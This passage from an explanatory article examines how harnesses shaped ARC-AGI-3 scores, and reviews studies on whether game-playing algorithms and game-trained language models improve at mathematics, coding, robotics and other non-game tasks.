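With the adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference. With the standard harness, it generally helped a lot, but the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps, with private reasoning off, the model reasoned in its visible replies, which the standard harness preserves. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

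TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison, which it had published itself, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months. Since September, ARC Prize has reported and labelled both kinds of score.

### Programs that write down the rules

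The annual contest excludes the companies' own models because entries must run offline on limited hardware. Entrants must publish their programs to receive prize money. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December 2026 with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came second. A year and a half earlier, Tufa Labs had won the trial contest with a network that mostly looked for actions that changed something.

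Other strong entries show how far methods had moved from such exploration. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final result. Its agents work roughly like this:

1. An agent forms a hypothesis about the game, for example that a certain key moves the red block.
2. It tests the hypothesis with a short series of actions.
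3. It saves the result in a file, under confirmed rules or ruled-out ideas.
4. It saves any useful piece of code as well, so that it can use it again on later levels.

The files remain when the model's working memory fills up, so they serve a similar purpose to the provider adapter. The agents don't adjust the network's weights to the test games, so everything they learn about a game is in the notes and the current conversation.

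Much of Frieder's work went into getting a large open model to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. The model has 176 billion weights, which would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest in three bits per weight. After six hours, the entry also switched to a version of the model that had been trained further with reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

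Elaborate additions don't always help. ARC Prize reports that one winner of an earlier prize in the contest scored best with all of its additions turned off. The same entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, which suggests that the designers succeeded in making the hidden games different from the public ones.

Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the best paper prize, give a model the complete record of what it has seen and done, and let it search that record with code. This avoids having to decide in advance which observations will matter. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness, which used the same idea.

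Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a program, compare the program's predictions with what has happened so far, and correct the program when they disagree. The model then plans its moves using the program as a forward model. EMPA also built its own forward model, but it could write rules only in VGDL, whereas Schema's model can write any program.

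With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games. That is higher than a typical run would score, because the team used the stronger model to repeat every game that scored below 80% and kept the better result. The public games are also easier, and developers can study them. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. The model could clearly do most of the necessary reasoning once the software organised it.

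GPT-6 Astra also wrote programs of this kind when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the movements of patrols, and check its predictions against the screen.

### Had the models practised on similar games?

The near-perfect scores are strong evidence that the best models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game. It is harder to tell whether they learned to do so through general training or through practice on similar games. The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, but they share the grid, the controls and the division into levels. A company could have a language model write thousands of games in that format and train its models on them. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but outsiders can't see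 everything that went into a company's training. Nothing published shows that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did this for ARC-AGI-3.

A simpler possibility is that the games leaked. Each time ARC Prize tests a company's model on the semi-private games, the screens pass through that company's computers, and ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of a leak. The contest's games are fully private and the programs run offline, so Tufa Labs' score of 72.56% shows that a program can do well on hidden games of this type without having seen them, although entrants do prepare for the format.

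Success at new games outside the format would be better evidence of general ability. Bigio and Sanders mention that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. That is encouraging, but the game is a sequel that has much in common with its well-documented predecessor. Testing the latest models on *AI GameStore*'s private games would be more informative, because those games differ widely from one another and already have human scores.

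ARC Prize doesn't regard the results as proof of general intelligence. It points out that its games are small and fully predictable, each with a fixed goal. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a player to come up with new ideas.

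## Does skill at games carry over to other problems?

The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 would matter more if progress at games also brought progress on other problems. The usual argument that it does has three steps:

1. Games demand planning, memory, exploration and learning.
2. The same abilities solve problems outside games.
3. Progress at games therefore brings progress elsewhere.

People may need to plan to win a game, but a program that wins it won't necessarily be able to plan when solving other problems. The program may win in another way, as Deep Blue did at chess, or it may learn to plan in a form that works only in that game.

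The argument also doesn't specify what carries over. It could be the algorithm, which engineers apply to a new problem and train from scratch. It could be the trained network, which would do better at mathematics because it had practised Snake. Or the score might predict how well a system will do elsewhere, even if the system learned nothing from playing the game. Luo and colleagues distinguish the first two because one algorithm can produce a separate network for every game, as it did on Atari. There is strong evidence that algorithms carry over, mixed evidence that trained networks do, and weak evidence that scores predict performance elsewhere.

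### Matrix multiplication as a game

DeepMind's AlphaTensor is the clearest case of a game-playing algorithm solving a problem outside games. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues describe it in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example in graphics and in neural networks. The standard way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications, because each of the four numbers in the result C is the sum of two products. The first of them is

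c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The saving grows with size, because a computer can treat a large matrix as a 2 by 2 matrix of smaller blocks. Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices this way takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

AlphaTensor searches for such shortcuts by playing a single-player game. For 2 by 2 matrices, the board is a 4 by 4 by 4 block of cells, with the numbers in A along one side, B along another and C along the third. A cell holds 1 if the product of its numbers from A and B is part of the sum that gives its number in C, and 0 if it isn't, so the game starts with eight 1s.

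In each move, the player multiplies a combination of numbers from A by a combination from B and adds the product to chosen places in C. The game subtracts the effect of this move from the board. The player has to bring every cell to 0 and loses a point per move, because each move uses one multiplication.

A cautious player can clear one cell at a time and finish in eight moves. Strassen's method includes the product

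(a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂), added to c₁₁ and c₂₂

Starting with this move changes eight cells. It clears two of the 1s but puts −1 in six empty cells, so the board now has 12 cells to clear instead of 8. Six more moves can still clear them all. A player who always took the move that cleared the most cells would never find this method, so the game rewards looking ahead.

AlphaTensor's search and learning methods come from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A network suggests moves and estimates how many more moves the position will need, and a tree search uses both. For 4 by 4 matrices, a move consists of 48 numbers, each a whole number from −2 to 2, which gives 5⁴⁸, or more than 10³³, possible moves. The search therefore considers only a sample of the moves the network suggests.

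AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices in 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method, in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. For a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 5 matrix in ordinary arithmetic, it cut the best known count from 80 to 76. Anyone can check these new results, so they are excellent evidence that an algorithm developed for games can solve a problem elsewhere.

### What the engineers had to rebuild

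DeepMind has also turned video compression and sorting into games. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues used MuZero to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video. The aim is to get the best picture within a size limit, which is awkward to express as a score, so they had the agent compete against its own past results on the same video, counting each attempt as a win or a loss. In tests, the videos needed about 6% less data for the same quality.

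*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that writes short programs one processor instruction at a time. AlphaDev found a way to sort three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18. Its routines are now part of a standard library for the programming language C++. They made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

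| System | Board | Move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | the products still needed | one multiplication | minus one point per move |
| MuZero for video | facts about the video and the frames compressed so far | compression setting for the next frame | win or loss against its own past results |
| AlphaDev | the program so far and its effect on memory | the next instruction | points for correctness and speed |

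For each problem, the engineers had to design everything in this table and a suitable network. AlphaTensor's designers also gave it practice puzzles with known answers, made by adding up random moves. None of the three systems started from a network that had played Go or Atari games. The general method of search and learning carried over, but all the knowledge of the problem was new.

The approach suits problems that already resemble games, with definite moves, automatic scoring and unlimited attempts, though it may not be the best one even for those. In 2025 another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. It used a language model to propose changes to programs and kept the programs that scored best, without setting the problem up as a game with a board and moves.

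### Language models that practise games

A trained network would support the argument more directly, since it would carry over what it had learned from playing. To test this, researchers train a language model on games alone and compare its results on other problems before and after. They usually use reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and a move, and the training makes text that led to success more likely.

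Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a vision-language model with 7 billion weights on two games and called the result ViGaL. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 by 10 board, and the model had to identify the best and worst next moves from a given position. In Rotation, the model received two pictures of an object and had to determine whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

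In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play against themselves at tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The opponent improves as the model does. Because one role can be easier than the other, the method subtracts the average result for a role from each result in that role. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so if the first player averages 0.2, a win in that role counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

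*lmgame-Bench* includes a training study with small versions of Sokoban and Tetris. The largest study in this group, *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), trained a model with 4 billion weights on 100 tasks drawn as grids of text symbols, including puzzles, arcade games and dungeon exploration. The table shows some of the results outside games.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
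|---|---|---|---|
| Snake and Rotation | three tests of maths with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| SPIRAL's three games, model not yet tuned to answer questions | eight tests, mostly maths | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| SPIRAL's three games, model already trained to reason | the same eight tests | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| Sokoban | school maths (GSM8K) | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Sokoban | shopping in a simulated online store (WebShop) | 7.0% | 19.1% |
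| 100 GlyphBench tasks | computer-generated reasoning problems (Reasoning Gym) | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| 100 GlyphBench tasks | maths competitions (MathArena) | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 GlyphBench tasks | repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 9.6% | 7.2% |

The drop on SWE-bench Verified and the small rise on a harder version of that test could each be due to chance. But the gain on Reasoning Gym is far too large to come from a lucky choice of problems, and it also appears when the researchers leave out the problems that are themselves games.

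*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a model trained on logic puzzles improved on hard mathematics. This additional training contained no mathematics problems, but the text the model first learned from would have included mathematics, as it does for any language model.

### How much of the gain comes from the games?

A language model may be able to solve a problem but stop too early, ramble or give its answer in the wrong form. Almost any training that rewards finished, reasoned answers could fix this, with or without games. The results from *SPIRAL* fit that explanation quite well. Three models that hadn't learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points, while two that had already learned to do so gained only 2.0 and 1.4.

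In the GlyphBench experiment, the model ran out of space on 22.6% of its answers to Reasoning Gym problems before training on games, and on 6.5% afterwards. That drop could be large enough to account for the 7.4-point gain in accuracy, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because training on mathematics or code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, and the model trained on code gained only 2.9 points.

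Some control experiments show that the content of the games matters. When Xie and colleagues trained their model on Snake with randomly chosen moves labeled as correct, its average score over three groups of tests hardly changed, from 49.1% to 49.4%. Training with the actual correct moves raised it to 62.3%. Liu and colleagues found that training against an opponent that moved at random made their model collapse. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but their model then learned to exploit that opponent and its reasoning stopped improving.

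Particular skills also seem to carry over. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for this kind of case-by-case analysis, and it found it in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions late in training. It found calculations of an average gain or loss in 78% of the games but only 28% of the mathematics solutions, probably because fewer mathematics problems call for them.

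The Snake prompts weaken the evidence that skill at the game carries over to mathematics, because they included advice written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Snake training raised the mathematics average from 47.7% to 49.4% with this advice, but only to 48.0% without it. The model therefore seems to have improved at mathematics mainly when the prompt told it to do mathematics while playing. Its scores on geometry and on questions about 3D scenes still rose substantially without the advice, so the games did help there.

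### Games compared with other training

Supporters of game training also claim that it can beat training on mathematics. Xie and colleagues report that their model, ViGaL, outscored MM-Eureka, a similar model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. That lead comes entirely from one of the two geometry tests, on which MM-Eureka scored just 3.8%, although the model it was built from scored 45.6%. A fall that large looks more like a problem with how MM-Eureka gave its answers than a loss of ability in geometry. On the other geometry test, MM-Eureka did better, with 53.1% to ViGaL's 51.0%. On the three mathematics tests, the gap between the two models was only half a point.

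Creus Castanyer and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same method to train separate copies of one model on games, mathematics and code. On Reasoning Gym, the model trained on games scored 63.5%, the one trained on mathematics 62.3% and the one trained on code 59.0%. The lead over mathematics was small, and the model trained on mathematics did best under shorter answer limits of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens (pieces of text).

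The mathematics training also repeated the same 100 problems, while the games could keep generating new situations. The comparison may therefore show the benefit of variety rather than of games. It still suggests that games can provide useful practice when good problems are scarce.

### Repeating the experiments

In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's official code on the smaller of its two Qwen3 models. Their trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, while the untrained model scored 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same set. The drop in the rerun is only two problems, so it doesn't show that the training does harm. But on a set of 500 problems, Feng and colleagues' trained model scored about 71%, compared with 78.2% for Liu and colleagues' model. Feng and colleagues used two processors instead of eight,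 so their training may have differed in ways that matter. Still, the unresolved discrepancy makes the gain of 10.5 points less certain.

Stratagem is their attempt to make games teach more general reasoning. It changes how strongly the model learns from each game:

learning signal = game result × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The game result is adjusted as in SPIRAL. GPT-4 scores the model's reasoning with φ, between 0 and 1, which is higher for general ideas such as listing cases and lower for habits such as "I have a weak card, so I fold". It also sets ψ, between −1 and 1, depending on whether the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game. A win worth 0.8 with φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1 becomes 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

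The model trained in this way scored 60% on AMC-23. On AIME 2024, a harder set of 30 problems, its score rose from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers to six. The method may work, but it no longer tests the effect of games alone, because GPT-4's ratings also pass on some of GPT-4's knowledge of good mathematical reasoning to the model.

A single training run can also mislead, and the GlyphBench comparison used only one run of each kind. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on three hidden-role games and then tested it on three others. In their main run, its win rate on the new games rose from 39.7% at the start of reinforcement learning to 54.4%. When they repeated the training, it rose to 51.4% and then fell to 38.1%. Both runs did equally well on the games the model had practised.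 If transfer to similar games varies this much between runs, one run is weak evidence about transfer to mathematics.

### Similar problems benefit most

*lmgame-Bench* trained a model on Sokoban and tested it on, among other tasks, Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The model's score rose from 9.0% to 29.5% when the problem appeared as a two-dimensional layout, but went from 64.7% to 64.1% when it appeared as ordinary text. If the model had become better at planning in general, its score on the text version should have risen too. It seems more likely that Sokoban taught it to read and move around grids.

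The improvement in WebShop is more surprising, since an online store looks nothing like Sokoban. Both tasks require a series of actions with feedback after each, so the model may have learned to keep track of what it had done. But it still failed more than 80% of the time, and its score for writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. Training on Tetris produced the same pattern, with smaller gains and a smaller loss.

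All these experiments used small models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They show that training on games can improve some kinds of reasoning, especially in a model that has had little similar training. They give little reason to expect that adding Snake would help a leading model much, since it has already been trained on vast numbers of mathematics and programming problems.

### Game recordings for robots

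Recordings of people playing games could also help train robots. Robot recordings are scarce because someone has to operate a real machine, while players record huge amounts of video at no cost to researchers. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 1,300 hours of play, then trained it further for robot tasks. It succeeded on 96.6% of tasks in LIBERO, a test in which a robot arm moves household objects. This shows that game recordings can be part of successful robot training, but models trained on recordings of robots had already scored about as well, and the test takes place in a simulator.

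The company General Intuition is pursuing the idea on a far larger scale. Its sister company, Medal, lets players share clips of their games and expects to receive three billion a year. General Intuition has raised more than $650 million in total, according to *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026). Its chief executive, Pim de Witte, says its models learn from billions of videos labelled with the players' actions and can act in real time in unfamiliar environments. He also says leading robotics models train on less than 1% as much action data.

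The amount of data is an advantage because games provide many examples of rare events that are hard to collect safely on real roads. De Witte points out that players have more car accidents in simulators on any given day than drivers have across the United States. But a crash in a game has no physical consequences, and game physics is often unrealistic, so a model could learn the wrong lessons. The $6.2 billion valuation reflects investors' expectations rather than what the models have achieved. Better evidence would come from training two otherwise identical robot models, one with the game recordings and one without, and comparing them on real machines.

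### Do game scores predict other results?

A game score could indicate how well a model handles other problems even if practice at the game taught it nothing else. A school might likewise use a puzzle to select good mathematicians without expecting the puzzle to improve anyone's mathematics. *lmgame-Bench* compared eight models' game scores with their scores on 20 other tests. It used rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests order the models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

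AI models' scores on Sokoban correlated strongly with their scores on mathematics and programming tests. Candy Crush scores correlated strongly with programming scores, and scores on the courtroom game Ace Attorney with language scores. Tetris and 2048 scores correlated with scores on pattern-recognition puzzles. The analysis excluded Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much between runs.

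Eight models are very few for this purpose. Five games and 20 tests give 100 pairs, and about five of these would look statistically significant by chance if no real link existed. The makers also tried to predict each game's ranking from five abilities, such as mathematics and visual understanding. The fit was very good for Sokoban, with a correlation of 0.93, but poor for 2048, at 0.25. The Sokoban fit is still unimpressive, because the method had six adjustable numbers and only eight models to fit.

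The choice of models could explain much of the link for Sokoban. With the harness, the five of the eight models that reason at length before answering all scored above zero, while the other three scored zero. Models that reason at length also do better at mathematics and programming, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two kinds of model. A more convincing study would use many models of the same kind and check whether their Sokoban scores predict anything that a mathematics test doesn't.

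In July 2026, OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, even though it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that if a network of points and lines stays in one piece no matter which single line is removed, it has a set of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. Anyone who had judged the model by its game score would have badly underestimated its abilities.

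The same model scored low on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The harness accounts for part of the low score, but mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 also make different demands. A conjecture states the whole problem at the start, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

The model succeeded at mathematics despite a poor game score, which counts heavily against using a single game score to measure general problem-solving. It also weakens the second step of the argument, because a model can evidently solve a hard problem even if it lacks some of the abilities these games demand or cannot use them in the games. This does not show that practice at games is useless. To test that, researchers would have to improve the model's play and then see whether it got better at anything else.

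### What happens when people practise games

Researchers who hope that game skills will transfer in AI often draw on studies of people. Xie and colleagues were partly inspired by studies suggesting that play builds general thinking skills, and *AI GameStore* cites research that links playing games to better attention and spatial reasoning. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have examined such claims for years and reached much less encouraging conclusions.

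*Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016) combined the results of 24 studies of chess lessons, mostly for schoolchildren. Children who had lessons did better than those who didn't by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a respectable effect in education. But hardly any of the studies gave the other children a different new activity, so the benefit might have come from extra attention, enthusiasm or novelty rather than from chess.

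A year later, in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, they found that better-designed studies of chess, music and memory training tended to show smaller effects. A randomised trial in 100 English primary schools found no effect of chess lessons on mathematics results a year after the lessons ended. *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability* (Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet, 2018) similarly found that video game training had little or no effect on general mental abilities.

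Chess masters tend to be more intelligent than average. Chess lessons don't seem to make people more intelligent, so the correlation probably arises because intelligent people are more likely to take up chess or do well at it. That is a good reason not to treat the correlations in *lmgame-Bench* as evidence that practising Sokoban would improve a model's mathematics.

The research on people also shows why experiments need a comparison with some other kind of training. Children may improve because they are excited about a new activity, so they need to be compared with children who learn a different new game. Similarly, a language model may improve at answering questions after almost any reinforcement learning. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' models trained on mathematics and code provide the needed comparison, and the advantage of games shrank to about one point when measured against mathematics.

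The comparison between people and models has limits. Training can change every weight in a network over tens of thousands of practice games, while a child in these studies might get 30 hours of lessons. Language models also write out their reasoning both when they play and when they solve mathematics problems, so a habit such as checking every case can carry over directly. A chess player mostly learns to recognise positions, which does not help with algebra.

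Models also start from very different levels of skill. People in these studies already have years of practice at planning and reasoning, and a new game adds little to it. In that respect they are more like the model in *SPIRAL* that had already learned to reason, which gained only 1.4 points, than the untuned model, which gained 10.5.
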